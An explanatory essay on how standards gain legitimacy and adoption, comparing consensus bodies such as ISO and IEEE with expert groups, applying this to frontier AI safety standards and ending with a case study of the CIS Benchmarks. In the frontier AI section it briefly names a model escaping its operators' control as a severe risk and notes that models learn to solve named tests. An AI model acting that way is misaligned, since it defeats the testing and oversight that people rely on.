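# Expert-written and consensus-body standards: legitimacy, adoption and frontier AI safety

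## What a standard is and what makes one legitimate

A standard is a document that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. There are standards for railway gauges, paper sizes and bicycle helmets, and also for less tangible things, such as how a company manages its computer security. Most standards are legally voluntary, but a customer, an insurer or a regulator can insist on one until refusing it is harder than following it. Who wrote a standard, and by what right, therefore matters even to people who had no part in writing it.

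Formal organisations write many standards. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works closely with its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO's *Consumers and Standards* gives their shared definition of a standard as a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, rests on consensus and has the approval of a recognised body. The wording comes from the field's general vocabulary, ISO's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), known as Guide 2, which ISO confirmed as current in 2024.

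Read literally, this definition excludes much of what engineers call standards, because it requires consensus and official recognition. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, compare it with a wider definition by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which covers any rules that expert bodies set, in law or in fact, for the quality or performance of a practice or product. Roberts and Ziosi keep the narrow definition because the wide one takes in too many kinds of document for a single study. A comparison between consensus bodies and expert groups needs the wide one, because under the narrow one the expert groups' documents would not count as standards.

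A consensus body is an organisation that adopts standards under formal rules on open participation, balance, voting and appeal. ISO is a network of national standards bodies whose committees negotiate and ballot international standards. IEEE is a professional association of engineers that wrote the wireless standards behind Wi-Fi. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, often written CEN-CENELEC, write European standards, some at the European Commission's request to support EU laws.

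An expert-written standard is one whose text is decided by a small group of people chosen for what they know rather than whom they represent. The CIS Benchmarks, for example, are lists of recommended secure settings for operating systems, cloud services and other software, published by the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The OWASP Top 10, from a foundation of software security specialists, ranks the most serious security risks in web applications. PCI DSS is a set of security rules for businesses that handle payment card data, from a council founded by the large card companies. It fits the definition least well, because the card companies have a financial stake in the text as well as expertise.

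Consensus also has a technical meaning. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the Guide 2 definition. Consensus is general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and "to reconcile any conflicting arguments". A note adds that consensus need not mean unanimity, so a lone objector cannot block a text. But somebody has to judge which objectors are an important part of the interests concerned and when their opposition counts as sustained, and much of the procedure in formal bodies exists to constrain that judgement.

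### The rules that consensus bodies accept

The most influential list of such rules comes from trade policy. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions, so it matters which standards count as international. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards, which WTO (2017) reprints in full.

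| WTO principle | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders could learn of a standard only when it was too late to change it. |
| Openness | A few countries could write rules for all the others. |
| Impartiality and consensus | The text could favour one supplier, country or region. |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards could distort markets, or stay in force after technology had left them behind. |
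| Coherence | Two international bodies could issue conflicting standards on one subject. |
| Development dimension | Poorer countries could have a right to take part and no means of doing so. |

The decision does not list approved organisations. Weiss (2016) concludes that the process, not the body's name, makes a standard international. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards developer with an obvious interest in that reading, but the text of the six principles supports him. The older bodies have built the principles into their own procedures. According to *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, the directives that govern drafting exist to safeguard the principles.

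In the United States, the corresponding rules come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits other organisations to develop American National Standards. ANSI (2025) defines due process as the right of any party with a direct and material interest to state a position and the reasons for it, to have the developer consider it, and to appeal. Nine requirements follow from this definition, and ANSI (2026) reminded developers in February that these requirements still apply unchanged.

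| ANSI requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Openness | Fees or membership conditions could keep out people whom the standard affects. |
| Lack of dominance | One strong company or faction could crowd out other views. |
| Balance | Producers, say, could fill most of the seats. |
| Coordination and harmonisation | Following one American standard could make it impossible to follow another. |
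| Notification | Work could begin and end before those affected heard of it. |
| Consideration of views and objections | A committee could collect comments and ignore them. |
| Consensus vote | A chair could announce an agreement that the members never gave. |
| Appeals | A breach of procedure could stand because nobody had a duty to hear the complaint. |
| Written procedures | A developer could change the rules halfway through. |

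Some of these requirements are weaker than their headings suggest. A developer "should" have balance, and one that lacks it must reach out to the missing groups. The historical criteria for balance limit each interest category to a third of the seats on a body that deals with safety standards, and to less than a majority on other bodies. Nobody tests for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

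The openness requirement bars a standards developer from "unreasonably" restricting voting membership on the basis of technical qualifications. Expert-written standards come from a small group deliberately chosen for its knowledge, so their defenders would have to show that this restriction is reasonable, or else give up the claim to due process and defend the standards on their quality.

The ANSI rules contain no test for that quality. All nine requirements concern who takes part, how the committee decides, or whether the text conflicts with other standards. A developer could meet all nine and still publish a standard that does no good. The WTO's principle of effectiveness and relevance comes closer, since it calls for procedures to find and review obsolete or ineffective standards, but its stated purpose is to ease trade.

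### Input, process and output legitimacy

Some standards hardly need anyone's approval. A manufacturer follows the rail gauge because its trains would not run otherwise. Roberts and Ziosi, borrowing a distinction from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, contrast such standards with those that limit harm to third parties, such as pollution. A company can gain by ignoring a standard of the second kind, so adoption typically needs pressure from regulators, customers or reputation. Safety standards are of this second kind, and a regulator or customer will push harder for a rule if the people who wrote it seem entitled to make it.

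That sense of entitlement is legitimacy, the belief among those affected that the standard-setter has the right to set the rule. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a survey of research on organisations, separates three grounds for this belief: self-interest (pragmatic legitimacy), approval (moral legitimacy) and taking the organisation for granted (cognitive legitimacy). A shopkeeper might accept card security rules because they cut fraud, because they seem fair, or because it has never occurred to her that a shop could do without them.

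Research on standards mostly uses a different division, which the political scientist Fritz Scharpf devised for judging democratic government. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) explains it with Lincoln's phrases, matching output legitimacy to government for the people and input legitimacy to government by the people. Schmidt (2010), writing on the European Union, added "throughput", or process, legitimacy for the quality of the process between input and output. Kanevskaia (2023), in *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization*, finds this threefold version the most relevant for standards in information and communication technology. A standard has input legitimacy if people accept it because of who took part, process legitimacy if they accept it because of how the participants decided, and output legitimacy if they accept it because of how well it works.

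*Standardization and the Democratic Design of Information and Communication Technology* (Iversen, Vedel and Werle, 2004) argues that even voluntary standards need legitimacy, because committees often settle the standards for a network technology before the network exists. Once people have bought compatible equipment, changing the standard is extremely difficult, and later users must live with choices they had no part in. *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization* (Werle and Iversen, 2006) concludes that voluntary standards need some democratic legitimacy just as mandatory ones do. It also observes that critics tend to discuss the shortfall in terms of input, while standards bodies focus on output, aiming for texts that many different groups will regard as good. Some bodies consider a wider range of values without involving the people who advocate them.

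International accounting rules show how a standard can have one kind of legitimacy and lack another. *Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) reconstructs their history from earlier studies, documents and interviews with seven standard-setters. The body that is now the International Accounting Standards Board began as a federation of national accounting associations. Its early standards combined the rules of different countries, some of them contradictory, so most members could find their own practice in the text. The result was a vague catalogue that satisfied neither national law nor the banks and investors who read company accounts. According to the paper, broad participation gave the organisation high input legitimacy, but the imprecision of its rules held back its output legitimacy.

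At the end of the 1980s the organisation began to remove alternatives that did not suit capital markets from its rules. It then cut its decision-making body from more than 50 people to 14, and from 2001 professional standard-setters ran it. Outsiders could still comment, but Botzem and Dobusch describe this as consultation more than participation. The European Union made the rules mandatory from 2005, the World Bank tied loans to them, and stock exchanges and banks required them by contract, until more than 100 countries had accepted them. As the rules spread, the objections changed. After the financial crisis the European Parliament and representatives of smaller businesses criticised the board for its lack of accountability, and it acquired a new supervisory body that included public regulators.

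Botzem and Dobusch read this as output legitimacy partly replacing input legitimacy, but warn against generalising from their two cases, the other being Microsoft Windows. They treat wide adoption as a source of output legitimacy because a coordinating rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. That reasoning is sound for accounting standards, since investors want to compare accounts across borders. It is weaker where users stay because switching is hard, which is Botzem and Dobusch's own explanation for much of the loyalty to Windows. It is weaker still for safety, because companies can follow a useless rule as easily as a good one.

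### Claimed, checked and effective use

Uptake, the use of a standard, has three degrees. Use is claimed when an organisation says it follows the standard. It is checked when someone has compared the organisation's conduct or products with the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. It is effective when following the standard reduces the harm it addresses. For example, a company may announce that its servers follow a CIS Benchmark, and an auditor may confirm the settings, but showing that the settings help would require comparing break-ins at similar companies with and without them.

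Trade rules recognise a formal version of the claim, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the supplier gives written assurance that the product meets the requirements and takes responsibility for it. The supplier may test the product in its own laboratory or use an independent one. According to the WTO, such systems often depend on adequate market surveillance, substantial penalties for false declarations, a suitable regulatory environment and working product liability law. Without these, buyers have little more to rely on than the supplier's reputation. The usual alternative is certification by an outside body, with an accreditation body vouching for the certifier's competence.

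There is little evidence on even the lowest degree of adoption. Roberts and Ziosi found no public dataset of who adopts which standards, which is one reason they interviewed 50 specialists. The interviewees reported that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, but named ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as an exception that companies had begun to use.

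It is even harder to show that a standard works when the harm it targets is rare. Card fraud happens daily, so researchers can compare its rate before and after a rule changes. They can't do this for a standard meant to prevent disasters that have never happened, because ten years without a disaster could result from either good rules or luck.

### Standards for frontier AI

That difficulty is acute for a standard covering the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. It would address severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. It would have to specify which dangerous capabilities developers test for and when, what results call for stronger safeguards, how to protect a model from theft, and who verifies all this. Several developers already publish frontier safety frameworks, their own rules for testing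 models and responding to dangerous capabilities. Because each company sets its own thresholds, a company can follow its framework without meeting a common standard.

Legislators have moved faster than the standards bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is written at the Commission's request to support the law, is presumed to conform with the law, so the people who write the standard in effect decide what compliance means. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (June 2026) still describes the standards for the Act's high-risk systems as "yet to be detailed". A code of practice fills the gap for the most capable models. Some American states require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but there is no settled standard for judging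 them.

The delay has drawn the Commission into the work. Hennessy and Mügge, drawing on documents, conference observation and ten interviews, report that EU officials have been exceptionally involved in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They worry that such steering could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. But legitimacy is also a reason for the steering, since a committee of company engineers has a weak claim to decide what counts as discrimination.

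Meanwhile, other groups, including the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) and the government institutes that test AI models, are writing documents that work much like standards. Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies handle well-established problems, while newer, faster institutions work with them to write the technical specifications at the leading edge. Their evidence comes from the study of bias in language models, where the hard disputes are over values. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen raises fewer disagreements about what is bad and more about what the tests measure. If anything, this strengthens the case for involving specialists in drafting, but it leaves open who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

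## Choosing who writes the standard

Anyone who wants a new standard can choose among four common ways to produce one. A small group of experts can write the text and publish it under its own name. Companies can form a consortium and write rules for their own industry. A formal body such as ISO or IEEE can take a draft through its committees and ballots. Or a small group can write a nearly finished text and hand it to a formal body for approval. The choice determines who can delay the text, which strongly affects how long the work takes and who accepts the result.

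A small expert group answers to almost nobody outside it, so it can correct a mistake as soon as its members agree. But the text's authority rests only on the members' reputations, and a company that dislikes a rule can fairly ask who appointed them. A government can give such a group some authority by inviting it to write the text, as the European Commission did when independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in under ten months.

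Consortia are often quick too. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006 working paper) describes special interest groups that are small, invitation-only and able to agree rapidly. Traditional standards developers let any willing party join and follow detailed, often cumbersome procedures, but outsiders tend to find their approval more convincing. Consortium members usually sell the products that the rules will govern, which helps when they bear the losses from a bad rule, as card companies do for some card fraud, but is a drawback when the losses fall on others.

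### The formal stages and how long they take

An ISO project has six stages. The times below come from *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a set of training slides from Standard Norge, Norway's national standards body.

| ISO stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A committee's member countries vote on whether to start the project. | 12-week ballot, or 8 weeks |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group write a draft and agree on it among themselves. | No fixed length |
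| Committee | The committee's member countries comment and seek consensus. | 8-week ballot, or up to 16 weeks; optional |
| Enquiry | All ISO member countries vote and comment. | 8 weeks for translation, then a 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Member countries vote yes or no on the final text. | 8-week ballot; only if the committee adds it |
| Publication | ISO's central office prepares and issues the standard. | A few months, overlapping with the steps before it |

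A committee can choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO's planning chart counts from the members' approval of the proposal, so these figures exclude the time spent writing the proposal and voting on it. The 24- and 36-month tracks end with the same 13 months of document preparation, translation, voting, comment handling and publication. The longer track gives the working group another year to draft. Dropping the final approval vote saves only about a month, because ISO still needs around four months to proofread and process the text. The fastest route in Standard Norge's slides takes nine months and requires a project to go straight from proposal to enquiry. CEN and CENELEC have adopted a comparable shortcut for their delayed AI standards.

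IEEE follows the same broad sequence, which AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes as common to all standards development. A sponsoring committee asks the IEEE standards board to authorise a project, and if the board approves, a working group has up to four years. The group writes a draft, and a separate pool of interested people votes on it, usually over 30 to 60 days. The voters are individuals or organisations, whereas ISO's are countries. If the text changes, further voting rounds of at least ten days follow. A review committee checks that everyone followed the procedure before the board approves the standard. IEEE 7000, a standard on handling ethical concerns during system design, took about five years, from 2016 to 2021.

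### Handing over a finished draft

ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology lets approved outside organisations submit what it calls publicly available specifications. These skip the working group and committee stages and go directly to the enquiry ballot. SPDX, a format for listing the components and licences in software, took this route. Volunteers in a Linux Foundation project had been writing and revising it in public for about ten years when a sister organisation, the Joint Development Foundation, submitted version 2.2.1. ISO published that version in 2021 as ISO/IEC 5962.

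The handover took little time and gave SPDX a status that government buyers and lawyers recognise. But the project released version 2.3 in 2022 and version 3.0 in 2024, so the edition with formal standing soon lagged behind the project's own. Software companies had already used SPDX for years, so the voters could judge something that worked, an advantage that a frontier AI safety standard lacks.

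The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement science, is trying a version of this route for AI. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads its AI standards group, explains that people kept telling the agency that they needed some standards as soon as possible and that the drafting needed a much wider range of expertise. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Anyone can comment by email or organise a listening session. NIST writes every draft up to that point and expects the standards body to change the text again.

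NIST picked two of four candidate topics: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing of AI systems. The documentation draft came out in July 2026, with comments open until 16 September, while the testing draft was still an outline. The pilot therefore took 16 months to produce a first public draft of one document. If that document entered ISO's 18-month track in January 2027, ISO would publish it in mid-2028, more than three years after the pilot began. On ISO's shortest track, which takes nine months, it would be published in autumn 2027. The pilot may well broaden participation, but it will save time only if the formal body accepts the earlier consultation in place of some of its own.

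### What slows a committee down

The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's basic technical standards. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which the group's chair judges without a formal vote. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, final version 2012), Simcoe asked why IETF standards took longer and longer to produce during the 1990s.

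He started from a bargaining model in which each committee member sponsors a rival proposal and the committee can adopt only one. In every round, the members spend resources to take part, the proposals may improve, and the member with the best one offers the others concessions for their support. A losing member accepts when π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV, where π(x, 0) is the value to a loser of a standard of quality x, b is the concession, γ is the fraction of the concession's value that reaches the loser, and βV is the discounted value of carrying on. Some delay is useful in this model because proposals get better with time. Delay becomes wasteful only if members gain privately from winning and concessions compensate the losers poorly.

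Simcoe tested this on 2,601 drafts that IETF groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. He measured private interest by the share of addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, which he nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio. To separate conflict from ordinary slowness, he compared standards, which the IETF endorses, with informational and experimental papers, which it publishes without endorsement. Both kinds go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over a paper that nobody has to follow. A difficult subject or a lazy group chair would delay both kinds.

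For each extra percentage point of company participation, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to the unendorsed papers. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so the estimate implies nearly eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days. The 7.8-day estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for controversial drafts switching from one track to the other. Delays were worst in the areas closest to commercial applications. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, though this difference was not statistically significant within working groups. Perhaps those authors had less to trade.

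Simcoe shows that the same procedure runs slower when more of the participants have a financial stake in the outcome. A consortium of AI developers would therefore be fast only on subjects where its members want much the same thing. Simcoe does not show that the delay did harm, and his model allows for a slower committee producing a better standard. Nor does he compare the IETF with a small expert group, since every committee in his data worked under the same rules.

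A safety standard could take even longer to agree. The IETF's members disagreed about which standard to have, but nearly all of them wanted one, and that shared wish pushes Simcoe's committees towards agreement. Companies that would gain by ignoring a safety rule can tolerate a long delay.

### Why weak proposals seek strict judges

Companies also choose where to take a proposal. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses a sponsor that wants users to adopt its technology and can choose which certifier judges it. A certifier here is any body whose endorsement users take seriously, including a standards organisation. Some certifiers care mainly about users, while others sympathise more with sponsors.

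In Lerner and Tirole's model, users gain U = a + b + c from adopting a standard, where a is the strength of the proposal that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that the certifier can discover, and c is concessions such as free patent licences. Users adopt if they expect U to be at least zero. An endorsement raises their estimate of b, which makes them more willing to adopt. A stricter certifier's endorsement raises that estimate more, but a stricter certifier is less likely to endorse the proposal.

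In an invented example without concessions, b is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. A proposal with a visible strength of −2 needs an endorsement that raises the expected value of b to 2. A certifier that approves every proposal with b above −6 is strict enough, because the average of −6 and 10 is 2. The proposal then has an 80% chance of approval. A proposal with a visible strength of −6 needs an expected b of 6, so its sponsor must find a certifier that rejects every proposal with b below 2, and the chance of approval is only 40%. The sponsor of the weaker proposal chooses the stricter certifier because a lenient certifier's endorsement would persuade nobody.

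On this reasoning, a developer with a poor safety reputation has the most to gain from a demanding outside body, while a trusted developer needs only a friendly consortium. But Lerner and Tirole's model includes only benefits to users and sponsors. A dangerous AI model might harm people who aren't its customers, and customers who bear none of the risk have little reason to insist on a strict certifier. Their finding that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive proposals therefore doesn't apply to safety.

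Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards organisations, most of them in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They scored each organisation's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by majority vote and dating from after 1995. A second score measured the concessions each organisation demanded on licensing terms and binding dispute resolution. The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier organisations tended to demand fewer concessions, as the theory implies.

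The study provides decent evidence about organisations' rules but only indirect evidence about sponsors' choices. The researchers found their sample through existing lists and referrals, and it leaves out organisations that had already failed. Only 9% of the organisations had a dispute-resolution mechanism, so one of the comparisons rests on about five cases. The researchers did not directly observe any sponsor with a weak proposal choosing a strict body. They found that friendlier organisations are more common in mature technical fields, and they use a field's maturity as a stand-in for stronger proposals.

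### Could government safety institutes write the standards?

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models and study their risks. Unlike companies and most standards bodies, these institutes have both technical staff and a public mandate. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, rates three arrangements for responsiveness (how fast each can write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether a broad range of countries and interests take part and endorse the result) and expertise.

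| Who would write the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly rich democracies | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low |

Fort suggests that the allied institutes work on safety thresholds, the United States and China on incident response plans, and ISO and IEC on common vocabulary. The division looks sensible at first sight, but the ratings behind it have no scale, method or scored example, and only a few of them have much support.

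The low rating for ISO and IEC's responsiveness is the best supported. Fort notes that ISO typically revises standards every five years, and ISO's own development tracks of 18 to 36 months support her point. The institutes' high rating for expertise also has some support, since the British institute was already testing models. Their high rating for responsiveness rests on the assumption that a small group of like-minded countries would move quickly, but Fort herself says that most institutes would need new mandates and more staff before they could write standards.

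The legitimacy ratings are less well supported. Fort gives the allied institutes a "Low", but she writes only that their exclusivity might slightly reduce their legitimacy, and adds that their standing at home might raise it. She gives the American and Chinese arrangement a "Medium" even though she expects it to work behind closed doors and to leave out industry, civil society and most poorer countries. She also allows for a version with just two countries, a narrower membership than that of the allied institutes. China's presence could justify the higher rating, but she would need to argue that it outweighs these drawbacks.

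Fort's "Low" rating for ISO and IEC's expertise also leaves out the institutes' staff, whom she counts when rating the first two arrangements. Yet in this third arrangement the institutes would be advisers and might place their experts in the working group. Despite the low rating, she then assigns this arrangement shared methods for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. By her own account, NIST considers that subject unready for standardisation until the science improves.

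Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat the conclusion that the institutes would be faster than ISO and IEC but might seem less legitimate, and add no evidence for it. The ratings are best treated as hypotheses. The one about speed could be tested cheaply by timing the institutes as they write one narrow standard.

### Ten doublings in 36 months

Speed matters in choosing who writes the standard because AI capabilities are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about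 every 3.6 months.

If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold over ISO's 18-month track, about 100-fold over the 24-month track and 1,024-fold over the 36-month track. The best public models in METR's report could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, so a 1,024-fold increase would bring them to tasks that take about 14 working years. These figures are extrapolations rather than forecasts, and the trend may well change. But even at half the pace, time horizons would grow 32-fold in 36 months.

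Starting with an excellent draft helps only to a limited extent. A text that is fully up to date when it leaves the working group still has 13 months of ISO's process ahead of it, enough time for a change of about 12-fold. The committee can update the text while answering comments, but Standard Norge's trainers teach that a substantially changed text should go through a second enquiry. Once the standard is published, the usual wait for a revision is five years.

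Some requirements hold up well under these conditions because they don't depend on how capable a model is. A standard can require a developer to test before release, keep records, name a person with the authority to stop a deployment, or report a serious incident within a set number of hours. But if a standard required new tests every six months, time horizons would triple between rounds, so it is better to tie testing to a measured jump in capability.

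Numerical thresholds and named tests go out of date quickly. Many proposals for regulating AI select models by the amount of computation used to train them, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computation a given capability requires. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One proposal calls for a review at least once a year, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. No ISO committee could revise a standard that often. Models learn to solve named tests, and small changes in how a tester words the questions can shift the scores considerably.

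Standards writers already seem to know that specific rules go out of date. NIST has said that its testing draft will not focus on specific methods. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, observes that ISO and IEC's documents on robustness and bias often don't give precise numbers. But Schiff also points out that requirements about process, though easier to verify, can turn into box-ticking, so the rules that last longest are also the easiest to satisfy on paper.

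A limit such as "The model must not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen" will mean the same thing as models improve, but the methods for testing whether a model complies will go out of date. A formal standard could therefore state the limit and the developer's duties, and leave the current tests and numerical thresholds to a companion document that a small expert group revises every few months. Because the experts could change the limit in practice by changing the tests, the formal standard would have to say who appoints the group, how much notice developers get of a change, and who can overrule the group.

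### Matching the route to the requirement

Experts have a much better claim to say whether a test works than to say how much risk the public should accept. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, a 2025 essay on internet standards, says that standards bodies have the technical knowledge and policymakers have the legitimacy to decide policy. Schiff worries that legislators who leave AI rules to technical bodies move responsibility from people whom voters can remove to committees that few voters have heard of. A consortium has the weakest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since its members profit from the activity in question. It is best suited to work where its members share both the problem and the consequences of failure, such as agreeing on a common format for exchanging reports of attacks on their systems.

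The legal effect a standard needs limits the choice of who writes it. In the EU, an expert text can gain the presumption of conformity by becoming a harmonised standard or a common specification adopted by the European Commission. Elsewhere, a regulator may be able to cite an expert group's document directly. The four considerations below will rarely all favour the same route, and when they conflict it is usually better to split the text between routes than to put all of it through one.

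| Consideration | If high | If low |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency: would the text be out of date before a committee could publish it? | A small expert group publishes now and sets a date for the next revision. | A formal body has time for its full procedure. |
| Testability: can independent testers check the requirement and get the same result? | Experts draft the test and hand it to a formal body, which can put it in the standard. | The formal standard covers duties and reporting, and an expert group keeps the trial methods in a separate document. |
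| Value-laden content: does the requirement settle who bears a risk, or how much of it? | A government or a broadly representative formal body decides, with experts as advisers. | An expert group can decide, or a consortium if its members bear the cost of failure. |
| Need for legal effect: must a law or regulator be able to rely on the text? | A formal body or a public authority adopts it, preferably from a finished expert draft if time is short. | An expert group or consortium publishes it, and customers decide whether to require it. |

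## Drafting with a small expert group, as the CIS Benchmarks do

The Center for Internet Security, or CIS, has drafted standards with volunteer experts since 2000, when it released its first Benchmark. It now offers more than 100, each recommending settings for a particular product such as Windows 11. Applying them is a form of hardening, which means closing the gaps that a product's default settings leave open to attackers.

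### From first draft to publication

CIS starts a Benchmark by gathering volunteers who know the product and agreeing the scope with them. These experts write a first draft on WorkBench, CIS's online platform. CIS then announces the draft and invites other people to join a "community" for that Benchmark, where they test the settings and comment on them. CIS's community leader reviews the comments with the experts and revises the text, in several rounds if necessary. After a final review, which lasts two weeks on average, CIS publishes the Benchmark.

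Anyone can register for free and join a CIS community, including employees of the company that makes the product. Contributors can propose changes, but only editors, who sign an agreement with CIS, can alter the text. CIS counts more than 12,000 members in its communities, but probably far fewer help with drafting, because people must join a community before they can download its files from WorkBench.

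CIS calls this a consensus process, but its web pages about it mention no vote, no appeal and no cap on any interest group's share of the experts. They describe a discussion that continues until the community reaches consensus, but not what happens if it never does. Presumably the leader and the experts decide, since they already settle which comments to accept. This makes the Benchmarks expert-written standards, even though anyone can comment. Someone who still disagrees can file a ticket after publication, and the maintainers will change the next release if they find the point applicable.

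CIS can manage without appeals because anyone who disagrees with a recommended setting can ignore it. CIS also gives paying members a tool for altering a Benchmark to suit their organisation. The lack of appeals matters more when an auditor or customer requires a company to follow a Benchmark, because the company must then justify each departure to them.

A group with few decision-makers can also revise its standards quickly. CIS commits to covering each new version of Windows within 90 days of its release, whereas ISO's shortest standard track takes 18 months.

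CIS is a non-profit organisation that gets most of its revenue from selling services. ProPublica's *Center For Internet Security Inc*, a compilation of its tax filings, puts its 2024 revenue at $132.8 million, with 70.8% from services and 28.1% from contributions. Ten years earlier, its revenue was $16.8 million, more than half of it from contributions. These figures don't separate the Benchmarks from CIS's other work, which includes monitoring the networks of state and local governments. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, supported some of that other work until its agreement with CIS ended on 30 September 2025. CIS's *2025 Year in Review* reports that the organisation spent more than $1 million a month to keep its services to local governments running until members' fees could fund them.

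CIS gives away the text of the Benchmarks and sells products that make them easier to use, mostly through a membership called SecureSuite that includes more file formats and scanning tools. It therefore has a good reason to spread the Benchmarks widely but less reason to keep them short, and some run to more than 1,000 pages. Paying members also have more say over which Benchmarks are written next. According to CIS's *Contributing to Benchmark Development* (2023), only they can post on the wish list for new Benchmarks, though anyone may offer to help write one.

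### One recommendation, part by part

CIS illustrates its format with recommendation 1.1.4 of the Windows 11 Enterprise Benchmark (version 1.0.0), which sets a minimum password length of 14 characters. The illustration omits the default value, which full entries include.

| Part | What the entry contains | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Level 1, for settings that are fairly quick to apply and leave machines usable. Level 2 settings suit places where security comes first, and careless use can cause trouble. | Decide how cautiously to proceed. |
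| Description | The exact setting and value, with advice to adjust the value to the organisation's needs. | See precisely what the rule demands. |
| Rationale | The attacks that the rule should hinder, such as guessing common words or trying every combination. | Judge whether these attacks are a real threat to the organisation. |
| Impact | The drawbacks: people may write long passwords down, and mistyping can lock them out. | Weigh the costs before adopting the rule. |
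| Audit | Instructions to open a named menu path and look at the value. | Get the same answer as any other auditor. |
| Remediation | Instructions to set the value at that path to 14 or more. | Apply the rule, or undo it later. |
| Default value | What Windows does if nobody intervenes: a minimum of seven characters on a computer in a company domain, and no minimum on a stand-alone one. | Compare the rule with the vendor's choice, and go back to that choice. |

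A reader can test most of this rationale without knowing who wrote it. For example, a standard keyboard offers 95 printable characters, so lengthening a random password from 8 characters to 14 multiplies the possible combinations by 95⁶, or about 735 billion. However, the reader must take the number 14 on trust, because the rationale supports long passwords in general but gives no reason to choose 14 over 12 or 16.

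The audit also covers only the setting. An organisation whose entire staff used "Password123456", which has 14 characters, would pass. The auditor would have checked that the organisation used the rule, but the rule would hardly be effective.

### Free documents and paid tools

CIS distributes the Benchmarks as free PDFs for non-commercial use. CIS's *Download Our Free Benchmark PDFs* says the aim is to spread them as "user-originated, de facto standards". By CIS's own count, people downloaded them more than a million times in 2019. Gilligan, writing as CIS's president in *Making a Difference and Building Capacity in 2023*, put the 2023 figure at 1.3 million. Downloads are weak evidence of use, since many people who download a Benchmark may never apply any of its settings.

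Applying hundreds of settings by hand is slow, so CIS offers tools. Its scanner, CIS-CAT, checks which recommendations a computer meets. The free version covers a few products, and the members' version covers more than 80 Benchmarks. Members also get build kits, which are scripts and policy files that apply the settings automatically.

CIS also sells Hardened Images, virtual computers that come with the settings already in place, through the main cloud providers. It reports that customers ran them for 1.28 billion machine hours in 2025, almost 5% more than the year before and equivalent to about 146,000 machines running all year. This is the best available figure for actual use, though it comes from the seller and customers can change the settings once a machine is running.

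Official documents cite the Benchmarks too. CIS's examples include a US Defense Department guide to cloud security, which accepts them as an alternative to the department's own configuration guides (STIGs). CIS also lists NIST's checklist repository, the payment card standard PCI DSS, and FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) describes the Benchmarks as more widely adopted in business than STIGs, but places FedRAMP among the programmes that require STIGs. In Europe, *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a case study of a company preparing for the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law, uses the Benchmarks for configuring devices.

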